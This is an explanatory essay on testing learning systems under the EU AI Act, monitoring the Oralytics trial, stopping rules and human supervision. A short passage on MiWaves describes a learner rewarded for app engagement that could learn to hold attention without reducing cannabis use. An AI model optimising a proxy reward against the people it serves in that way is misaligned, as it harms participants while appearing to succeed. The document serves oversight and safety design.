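Article 60 of the EU AI Act first requires a written plan that describes the test's aims and methods, where it will take place, who will be involved, how long it will last and how the developer will monitor it. For a system that learns, the plan should also state which actions the system may take and how it chooses among them.

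The developer submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not provide for tacit approval, where the developer has to wait for a decision. A hospital or city should not treat tacit approval as a finding that the test is safe, since the authority may not have read the plan.

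Article 60 leaves in place any ethical review that other laws require, as well as the existing rules on testing medical devices. A test of a system that learns to adjust insulin doses will therefore normally go before an ethics committee too. A traffic-signal test may have no other outside reviewer, so tacit approval after 30 days without a reply from the market surveillance authority matters more there.

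Next, the developer registers the test and receives an EU-wide identification number. Tests on critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic, go into a national register instead. Even the entries in the EU register are open only to the authorities and the European Commission unless the developer agrees to publish them, so a pedestrian usually can't look up what is being tested at the local junction.

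A test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six without a new approval by notifying the authority and explaining why. The time limit does not cap the number of people exposed. A six-month test at a junction used by 20,000 drivers a day covers about 3.6 million journeys, so the plan's limits on place and population do more to contain the harm.

The time limit can also end a medical test before it has enrolled enough patients to answer the research question. A hospital that enrols 30 patients a day would have about 5,500 after six months. Even if none of them suffered a serious error, the rule of three means that the test could not rule out an error rate of about one in 1,800. If the outcome is survival at thirty days, the results for patients enrolled in the last month will not be known until after the test has ended.

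Participants in a test must give the informed consent described in Article 61, and the developer must protect those who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The developer and the hospital or road authority must agree in writing who is responsible for what. Participants who withdraw can have their personal data deleted, but withdrawal does not affect "the activities already carried out", so the Act doesn't settle whether the developer has to retrain the learner.

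Both the developer and the operator must supervise the test through people with suitable qualifications, training and authority. Under point (k), it must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This condition suits a triage system because a nurse can put a patient back at the top of the queue.

Point (k) is much harder to apply to a system that acts by itself. An insulin pump can't take back a dose, and a traffic signal can't withdraw a green light from a driver already in the junction. A strict reading would prevent tests of both. A looser reading would require only that staff can override the system and correct the effects, for example by giving the patient glucose or restoring the old signal timings. The looser reading is more plausible, since lawmakers extended Article 60 to medical devices, some of which act automatically. An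 authority should still ask how much time passes between a decision and its effect, and who could intervene in that time.

If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it and act immediately to reduce the danger. If the developer does not reduce the danger, it must suspend the test until it has, or end the test. It also needs a procedure for recalling the system quickly. The authority can inspect without warning, and can suspend or stop a test that breaks the conditions. The developer is liable for damage under existing European and national law. An injured person must still prove whatever that law requires, which may be difficult if a learning system has changed since the injury.

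### Article 60a and the missing condition

Vehicles, aircraft and trains are mostly outside the EU AI Act because they have their own safety laws. Article 60a of the Act gives them a testing route that member states may choose to offer. To offer it, a state must adopt a framework, alone or with other states, and notify the Commission before using it. The Omnibus also moved machinery into this group of products, so a hospital might test its triage software under Article 60 and a high-risk delivery robot under Article 60a.

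Each framework must apply Article 60's conditions (d) to (j), along with its rules on ethical review, withdrawal, inspections, incidents and liability. It doesn't have to apply conditions (a) to (c), which cover submitting, approving and registering the testing plan, or (k), which covers reversibility.

| Condition | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Throughout the EU | Only where a state has adopted a framework |
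| Testing plan | The authority approves it | The developer and authority agree on it |
| 30 days of silence | Counts as approval, if national law allows | Does not count as agreement |
| Registration of the test | Required | Not required |
| Six-month limit, consent, qualified oversight | Required | Required |
| Decisions can be reversed and disregarded | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports and liability | Required | Required |

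The agreed plan improves on approval by silence, since an official has to take part in the decision. Leaving out point (k) is more troubling, and neither the law nor its preamble gives a reason for it. The drafting history suggests that the omission was deliberate. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal, applied only three parts of Article 60 to vehicles: testing before marketing, participants' right to withdraw, and developers' liability. The final law added conditions (d) to (j), including consent, the time limit and oversight, but not (k).

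The most likely explanation is that nobody can reverse a braking decision, so applying point (k) strictly would have prevented the tests that Article 60a was meant to permit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the insulin pump and the traffic signal raise the same problem and point (k) still applies to them. Lawmakers may also have preferred to leave the technical safeguards to authorities that know vehicles and aircraft.

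Article 60a relies on the agreed plan, qualified supervisors, the duty to suspend a dangerous test and a general requirement for "a high level of protection", rather than on reversibility. None of these ensures that anyone can prevent a particular collision; Uber's car in Tempe had a safety driver and still crashed. A national framework could close much of this gap by requiring emergency braking that works independently of the software under test, such as the Volvo system that Uber had disabled. It could also cap speeds and the number of cars until the developer has evidence from the kind of road used in the test.

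The choice of conditions creates two smaller problems. Article 61 requires the developer to tell participants how they can ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded, which is of little use to a passenger if the car's decisions take effect at once. It also requires the developer to give them the test's EU-wide identification number, but Article 60a doesn't require the registration that produces that number. National frameworks will have to supply a substitute for each requirement.

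Article 60a also allows some exceptions to vehicle law. A test must comply with the sector's own rules, but those rules cannot block it "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". An authority should ask the developer to list every vehicle rule it wants to set aside and explain what will protect people instead.

### Learning after release

Article 60 fits a learning system reasonably well during the test, as long as the testing plan describes how the system may change. But it only covers testing before the system is marketed or put into service. A system that keeps experimenting after that no longer needs a testing plan, an end date or consent under Article 61.

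Suppose a system triages 300 patients a day and tries a less-favoured ranking on 5% of them. During a test, those 15 patients a day must first agree to take part, and the test must end within a year. After release, the same system could explore on nearly 5,500 patients a year, and the Act would not require their consent. Medical law or research ethics might still require it.

Other parts of the Act do apply to the released product. Article 43 normally requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the developer determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the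 requirements as it changes.

The European rule on changes "determined in advance" resembles the FDA's change plans, but the amount of outside review varies. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, checks most medical software, whereas the developer of a traffic-management system assesses its own product. Outsiders may therefore never have examined the planned changes to a traffic system. A city that buys one should ask for a list of these changes and have its own engineers review it.

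It is also unclear whether a developer can include exploration in the list. Article 43 concerns changes to the system and its performance, and a developer could describe exploration as part of how the product normally works. An assessor could object that exploration conflicts with the duty to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. The assessor has the better argument when the system tries unfamiliar doses, but that argument is weaker when the system chooses between two accepted treatments whose effects are equally uncertain.

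Article 15 deals with the narrower danger that a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from. If triage software ranks a group of patients too low, staff may see them late and record less about them, leaving the software with little evidence that could correct the ranking. Developers must design learning systems to eliminate or reduce such feedback as far as possible. The Omnibus also gives systems that "learn from their environment" their own code in the list that notified bodies use to declare what they can assess. This should make it easier to find an assessor with the right expertise, but the code does not limit what the systems may do.

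The rule in Article 43 on changes determined in advance does not apply to vehicles. Vehicle law is due to adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which include the requirement on feedback. Until then, learning after release falls under type approval, the procedure by which authorities approve a vehicle model before sale, and the existing rules on software updates.

Eriksson's *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026) examines the EU's first type-approval rules for automated driving. Eriksson argues that the rules never resolve the uncertainty about how the cars will behave, and instead rely on road tests and on surveillance after sale. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of an endless experiment. That description is fair for a car that learns continuously, but goes a little far for one whose software stays fixed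 between releases. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) similarly regards the AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning".

### Before the high-risk duties begin

Article 60 has applied since August 2026, but the requirements that its tests are meant to check will not bind developers until December 2027 or August 2028. Although the article that classifies systems as high-risk is also delayed, a developer would have a weak case for arguing that nothing is high-risk yet, since Article 60 refers directly to the Act's lists and would otherwise have had nothing to cover when it took effect.

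Until then, developers have a reason to skip testing. In early 2027, a company that tests signal software that counts as high-risk will need a plan, approval and consent from the participants. The Act will require none of these if the company puts the software straight into service across the city, and the high-risk requirements won't apply yet either. As with the hospital posters, the law is stricter about a limited trial than about an untested change for everyone. The difference is smaller for medical devices and cars, which need approval under their own laws before anyone can sell them.

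The high-risk rules will apply to systems released before the deadline only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the Omnibus's preamble, this exemption covers later copies of the same model "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged".

The preamble does not explain what that means for a system that keeps learning. A developer could say that the design is the learning method, which stays the same even if the system's decisions change every night. A regulator could reply that after a year of updates patients are getting a different treatment policy. The regulator's reading protects people better, because the developer's would let a system released in 2028 keep changing without ever meeting the new requirements. In 2025 the Commission was preparing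 guidelines on substantial modifications, which could also address this question.

### Whether any country is using Article 60a

It is not clear whether any member state had adopted an Article 60a framework by early December 2026, or whether any authority had approved a test under either article. States must notify the Commission of a framework, but Article 60a doesn't require them to publish the tests they allow, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that no test has been approved.

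Countries are testing automated vehicles under other rules. *EU Countries*, Connected Automated Driving's guide to national law, notes that each country has its own regulatory framework. In July 2026 the Belgian company Aidoptation received a permit to test a Level 4 car on motorways at 120 km/h, the first such permit in the EU according to *EU's first Level 4 self-driving highway test* (Popa, 2026). This was before Article 60a took effect, and the AI Act might not have covered the car anyway, because the company uses "deterministic models, not AI".

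According to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026), 18 member states signed a declaration in June promising to work on common approval principles and coordinated permit procedures. The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026) put the total at 22 countries by the end of September, including non-EU Norway. But electrive's *17 EU member states eye ‘cross-border’ autonomous driving tests* (2026) describes the declaration as non-binding, and signing it does not create a framework under Article 60a. A city that receives a road test proposal should therefore ask which national law permits the test, and whether that law includes the time limit, consent and incident reporting that Article 60a would require.

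## Monitoring a running experiment and stopping it

Article 60's duty to suspend a dangerous test helps only if someone notices the danger. The published account of Oralytics, a trial of toothbrushing reminders, describes in unusual detail what went wrong while the learning algorithm was running and who noticed.

### How Oralytics worked

The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles (an early account gives 70). For 70 days, each person used a toothbrush that recorded their brushing and an app that could show prompts. A bandit algorithm chose twice a day whether to send each person a prompt, and every Sunday it updated its decision rule using everyone's results.

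*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, a form of Thompson sampling. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for how much a prompt would help, given the time of day and the person's recent brushing, prompts and use of the app. It is more likely to send a prompt when more of that range is favourable. The chance of a prompt stays between 20% and 80% so that the results remain usable for later analysis.

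The researchers also planned for breakdowns. Each morning the software drew up a schedule for the rest of the person's 70 days. The phone saved this schedule in case it lost contact with the server. The schedule used current data for that day, estimates for the next two weeks and even odds after that. If the software couldn't build a schedule, it chose each action at even odds. If data arrived damaged, the software stored them but did not learn from them.

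For every decision, the system recorded the person's circumstances, the probability of a prompt, the action and the result. It also kept the random seeds and code versions. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) treats such records as a condition for learning from past deployments, because others must be able to get the same results from the same data and steps. If a probability is missing, an engineer may be unable to reconstruct it after the code has changed, and importance sampling doesn't work without it.

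### The faults and who found them

The team graded faults by colour. A red fault harms participants' experience or makes the data useless, so engineers must fix it immediately. A yellow fault stops the learner from learning or using its latest rule, but a fallback continues to make decisions. A green fault only needs to be documented so that analysts can account for it.

Staff checked by hand for one red warning sign, a week in which a participant got a prompt at every opportunity or at none. A threshold like this can produce false alarms, because a participant whose probability of a prompt stays at the 20% minimum has a 4% chance of getting none in a week even if the system is working properly.

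The trial recorded no red faults and 15 yellow ones, counting each day separately. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, list them:

| Dates | Fault | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 November 2023 | Learner offline | 23 | Schedule saved on the phone |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Learner offline | 24 | Schedule saved on the phone |
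| 30 October, 17 November and 21 February | Learner could not read its database | 1, 1 and 5 | Even odds |
| 25–30 November 2023 | App data missing | 1 | Data left out of learning |
| 15–16 December 2023 | App data missing | 1 | Data left out of learning |

The November gap in the app data occurred because the learner exceeded a central server's limit on requests per minute. It requested each participant's data from the server, so the number of requests grew as more people joined. Once the requests passed the limit, the server returned empty responses. An automatic email alerted the engineers, who arranged a more efficient way to request the data. A test with ten people would probably not have revealed this fault, because it appeared only as the trial grew.

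Staff found another fault themselves early in the trial, when they saw on a dashboard that few participants had any prompts scheduled. The learner was working, but the server had timed out before receiving all the schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones. Engineers fixed the timeout on the next business day.

The team classed the blank schedules as a green fault because the learner had not caused them. But some participants got no prompts, which better fits the definition of a red fault. An operator should grade a fault by its effect on people, whichever component caused it. The count of red faults also leaves out an engineering error that made the records of seven participants unusable.

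### The 2026 results

In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, the final account of the monitoring, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) conclude that the system caught faults in real time and that the fallbacks protected participants. The evidence supports this conclusion for technical breakdowns.

*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem that none of these alarms covered. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed, the participant had brushed before the prompt arrived. A dashboard that counted prompts would not have shown this. Participants had stated their usual brushing times before the trial, and the system never updated them.

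The researchers are now testing adaptive timing in a randomised trial. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of a registry entry, gives a target of 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027.

Dashboards can also show patterns that aren't real. During the first trial, the learner's estimates suggested that morning prompts helped people who brushed poorly, had received several prompts recently and had not opened the app. But similar trends appeared by chance when the researchers ran 500 simulations of the trial in which the prompts had no such benefit. The apparent benefit of evening prompts for poor brushers who had received few prompts passed the same check.

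### What does not carry over to intensive care

Complete records and a fallback chosen in advance would be just as useful in intensive care. But the fallback should not be a random choice at even odds, which is acceptable only when both actions are harmless. Giving or withholding a drug that raises blood pressure can harm a patient. When an algorithm that learns how to dose a drug fails, the patient needs a dose that a clinician has already approved, or a clinician who takes over.

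A saved schedule would also go out of date much faster in intensive care, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse in minutes, while brushing habits change little overnight. Leaving damaged data out of the learning is riskier too. Readings may go missing when staff disconnect a patient for surgery or a scan, so the learner would have less data on the sickest patients' care.

Trella and colleagues also describe MiWaves, a trial of an app meant to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the learning algorithm's list of participants did not change, so one participant got a decision meant for another. The developers fixed this within a day, which was fast enough for app messages but would be far too slow if the algorithm were setting insulin doses.

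A larger gap in the colour scheme is that yellow faults cover technical failures but not poor learning, which can happen when the participants no longer resemble the people the developers designed the system for. A learning algorithm in intensive care could pass every technical check while giving larger doses to the wrong patients, and the error would be visible only in the patients' outcomes.

### How often to look at the results

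Suppose two dosing rules are equally good and a hospital compares their death rates at the 5% significance level. A single comparison gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the hospital checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rises to about 14% with five checks and about 32% with 50. Five independent tests would give a rate of 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%, but the rate here is lower because each check includes the earlier patients.

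Group-sequential boundaries correct this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. They use the statistic z, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. A single test stops at z = 1.96. For five looks, Pocock's boundary is 2.41 every time, while O'Brien and Fleming's is

z = 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k,

which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. Both keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

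For each of these boundaries, the table shows how many more deaths one group must have than the other before the trial stops, assuming that about 20% of patients die and that the groups are equal in size.

| Patients in each group | Uncorrected 5% test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 20 | 37 |
| 400 | 23 | 28 | 37 |
| 600 | 28 | 34 | 37 |
| 800 | 32 | 39 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 44 | 37 |

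Researchers like O'Brien and Fleming's boundary because it barely changes the final test, but it lets a trial continue despite a lot of early harm. The trial would continue even after 30 additional deaths among the first 200 patients on a new dosing rule. A hospital can use this boundary for declaring the new rule better and a less strict one for stopping because of harm. The hospital will then abandon some harmless rules by mistake, but that is usually the less serious error when patients can return to standard care.

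These boundaries suit planned looks. Staff who want to check a learner every day can use an always-valid test instead. Suppose the hospital accepts a complication rate of 10% and wants to detect a rise to 20%. It starts with a score of 1, then multiplies the score by 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 for each patient with a complication and by 0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 0.89 for each patient without one. It stops the learner if the score reaches 20.

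If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often staff check it. If the true rate is 20%, the score reaches 20 after about 70 patients on average.

The test remains valid when the learner changes its rule, as long as 10% is the right standard for each new patient. That standard can change with the season, as it can for a conservative bandit, so the hospital gets a fairer comparison by keeping a randomly chosen group on standard care throughout the experiment.

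### What a data monitoring committee does

The people who built a learner should not be the only ones to decide whether it has crossed a boundary. In many trials, a data monitoring committee does this. It is an independent group that usually includes doctors and a statistician. The committee sees results by treatment group, which the researchers do not, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. It should receive results for each site as well as the total, which the board for the kidney-alert trial never did.

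Weekly updates make the committee's task harder. If it meets every three months, the results may come from 13 versions of the dosing rule. Suppose 8% of each week's patients die during the first 12 weeks, then an update raises the rate to 12% in the last week. With equal numbers of patients each week, the average is 8.3%, which hides the increase. The committee should therefore see results for each version. Since one week may include too few patients to show a difference in deaths, it also needs a report on which patients would now get a different dose and how much their doses would change.

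Engineers can also infer the results from the learner's changing odds, just as patients can. Hospitals can limit this by showing most engineers only technical alarms and giving the committee its own engineer, who can examine the assignments.

"Stop" can also mean several things. Freezing the learner ends its updates but leaves the current rule in use, even if that rule is causing the harm. Restoring last month's version helps only if the fault arose after that version. Ending all automated dosing is safest when nobody knows the cause, provided the ward has enough staff to take over. The committee should decide before the trial when it will recommend each option.

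The Oralytics researchers wanted to avoid unplanned changes to the algorithm, because in a registered trial these make it hard for others to know what was tested. This is a good reason not to adjust reminders, but it should never delay a safety change to a dosing rule. By registering possible safety changes in advance, an operator can make them promptly and still keep a clear record of what was tested.

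### International guidance on adaptive trials

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, is working on common guidance for trials that change midway. It endorsed its draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, on 25 June 2025. The FDA published the US version, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), that September, labeled "Not for implementation".

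The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* explains that the draft guideline covers confirmatory trials with changes specified in advance and based on an interim analysis. Pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials* lists principles that include controlling false alarms, estimating treatment effects properly and protecting the trial's integrity. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies and European industry groups broadly praised the draft but objected to having to justify an adaptive design. They thought this would take more effort than justifying a conventional one.

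Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* reports that the final guideline from ICH's June 2026 assembly was an annex on good clinical practice, not E20. The assembly was due to meet again in Prague on 17 and 18 November. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports the adoption of a guideline on how long medicines keep, but it is unclear whether E20 also became final. Operators should treat E20 as a draft until ICH publishes a final text.

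Even once finalized, E20 might not govern how a learning algorithm treats patients. Trella and colleagues distinguish algorithms that change a trial's design from those that are part of the treatment, as in Oralytics. For example, a hospital could assign half its patients to an algorithm that learns how to set doses and half to usual care, and keep that split throughout the trial. The trial's design would not be adaptive, even though the algorithm might change the treatment every week.

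### When results arrive a month late

A stopping rule can use only the results available so far. If the triage experiment described earlier enrolled 1,000 patients a day, 30,000 would enter it before the first day's thirty-day results were complete.

The hospital also needs enough results to recognise a problem. Suppose it splits patients evenly and one rule has a death rate of 6% instead of 5%. About 20,000 complete results will usually reveal the difference. At 1,000 patients a day, enrolling them takes 20 days and the last results arrive 30 days later. By then 50,000 people have entered, and 250 of the 25,000 on the worse rule have died who would have lived under the other. Slower enrolment reduces the loss:

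| Patients enrolled per day | Days until the hospital has the evidence | People enrolled by then | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 250 |
| 250 | 110 | 27,500 | about 138 |
| 100 | 230 | 23,000 | 115 |

In every row, 100 of the deaths are among the first 20,000 patients. The rest are among people who enrolled while the hospital was waiting for results. The hospital could avoid these additional deaths by enrolling 20,000 patients in 20 days and then pausing until their results were complete, as long as everyone got the better-established rule during the pause. But if the new rule is better, slow enrolment and pauses delay its benefits.

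### Early warnings and how they mislead

A hospital can get a much earlier warning than thirty-day mortality provides by comparing deaths within a week of arrival, using only patients who arrived at least a week ago. However, this comparison can favour a treatment that merely postpones deaths from the first week to the third.

Other early measures are less direct. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. The trial included only people whose irregular heartbeats had already been suppressed by the drugs. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Monitoring only heart rhythms would have made the treatment look successful.

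The problem is worse if the early measure is also the learner's reward, as in the blood-pressure example. MiWaves rewarded its algorithm when people engaged with the app, assuming that engagement would reduce cannabis use. If that assumption was wrong, the learner could get better at holding people's attention without helping them use less cannabis. On a road, a controller rewarded for avoiding sudden braking might learn to brake too late.

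Early measures are therefore safer as reasons to stop than as reasons to continue. A jump in cases of dangerously low blood pressure justifies a pause even before anyone knows whether more patients will die, but the thirty-day check should go ahead even if blood pressure stays normal.

### Can a human supervisor catch the error?

Operators often rely on a person who can override the system. This worked in Oralytics because staff noticed the blank schedules, but they had hours or days to do so. Clinicians who use AI advice have less time, and the advice can influence their judgment.

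Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's advice available. Those who saw only correct advice averaged 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases averaged 73.3%. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, but also has more interruptions, so the trial may not overstate the problem.

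Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to notice mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

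A team of remote operators large enough for an ordinary day can be too small when many driverless cars have the same problem at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm this. Waymo said that a surge of these requests had delayed the answers. Remote operators also cannot prevent a collision that the software recognises only a second beforehand, as in Tempe.

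None of this evidence concerns systems that explore, which could be harder to supervise. An exploratory dose deliberately differs from the usual one, so a nurse can't easily tell it from a mistake. If nurses override most exploratory doses, the system gets little useful data, but if they get used to accepting unusual doses, they may accept a dangerous one. The screen should therefore label exploratory doses and also show the standard dose.

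Dangerous errors may also be too rare to keep people alert. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous and a nurse approves 50 per shift, the nurse will see a dangerous one about once every 20 shifts. An operator can insert known errors into simulated cases and measure how many of them staff catch. A supervisor who has never taken such a test should not count as a safeguard in the estimate of harm.

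### A monitoring plan

The plan below is for the sedative-dosing learner described earlier, which starts with 200 patients. The thresholds are examples, and the hospital's clinicians and ethics board would have to set their own.

| What is watched | By whom | Threshold | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses outside the approved range | Pump software that the learner cannot change | Any | The pump blocks the dose and gives the standard one |
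| Missing or old readings | Automatic alarm to the nurse | Older than five minutes | The pump returns to the standard dose; the nurse takes over |
| Amount of exploration and weekly changes to the rule | Engineer on call | More than the ethics board approved | The engineer restores the last approved version |
| Overdoses that need emergency treatment | Nurses and the duty pharmacist | One for that patient; three among the first 200 for everyone | Any nurse or doctor for one patient; the pharmacist for everyone |
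| Errors inserted into simulated cases | A clinician from outside the project | Staff miss more than one in ten | The head of the unit |
| Deaths and complications compared with standard care, by site and version | Data monitoring committee | The boundary set before the trial | The committee; the hospital agrees in advance to comply |

The hospital should calculate how often each threshold would be reached at different overdose rates. If the true rate were 0.5%, the upper limit in the earlier estimate, the chance of three or more overdoses among 200 patients would be about 8%. If the rate were 2%, the chance would be about 76%, so a threshold of three would miss the higher rate about 24% of the time. If the board finds that unacceptable, it can lower the threshold to two, but this would cause more false alarms.

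Stopping the learner should be easier than restarting it. A nurse should be able to turn it off for a patient without an engineer's permission. But the engineers should not restart it for everyone until the data monitoring committee has reviewed the cause of the fault and the evidence that the repair works. Before the first patient enrols, the ward should practise a shutdown at night, when the fewest staff are available to take over the dosing.

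A city can use the same plan for traffic signals. The conflict monitor and locked crossing times serve the same purpose as the pump software, and the duty traffic engineer can restore the old timings. Someone outside the signal team should review pedestrian waits, near misses and injuries at each junction and have the authority to end the test.
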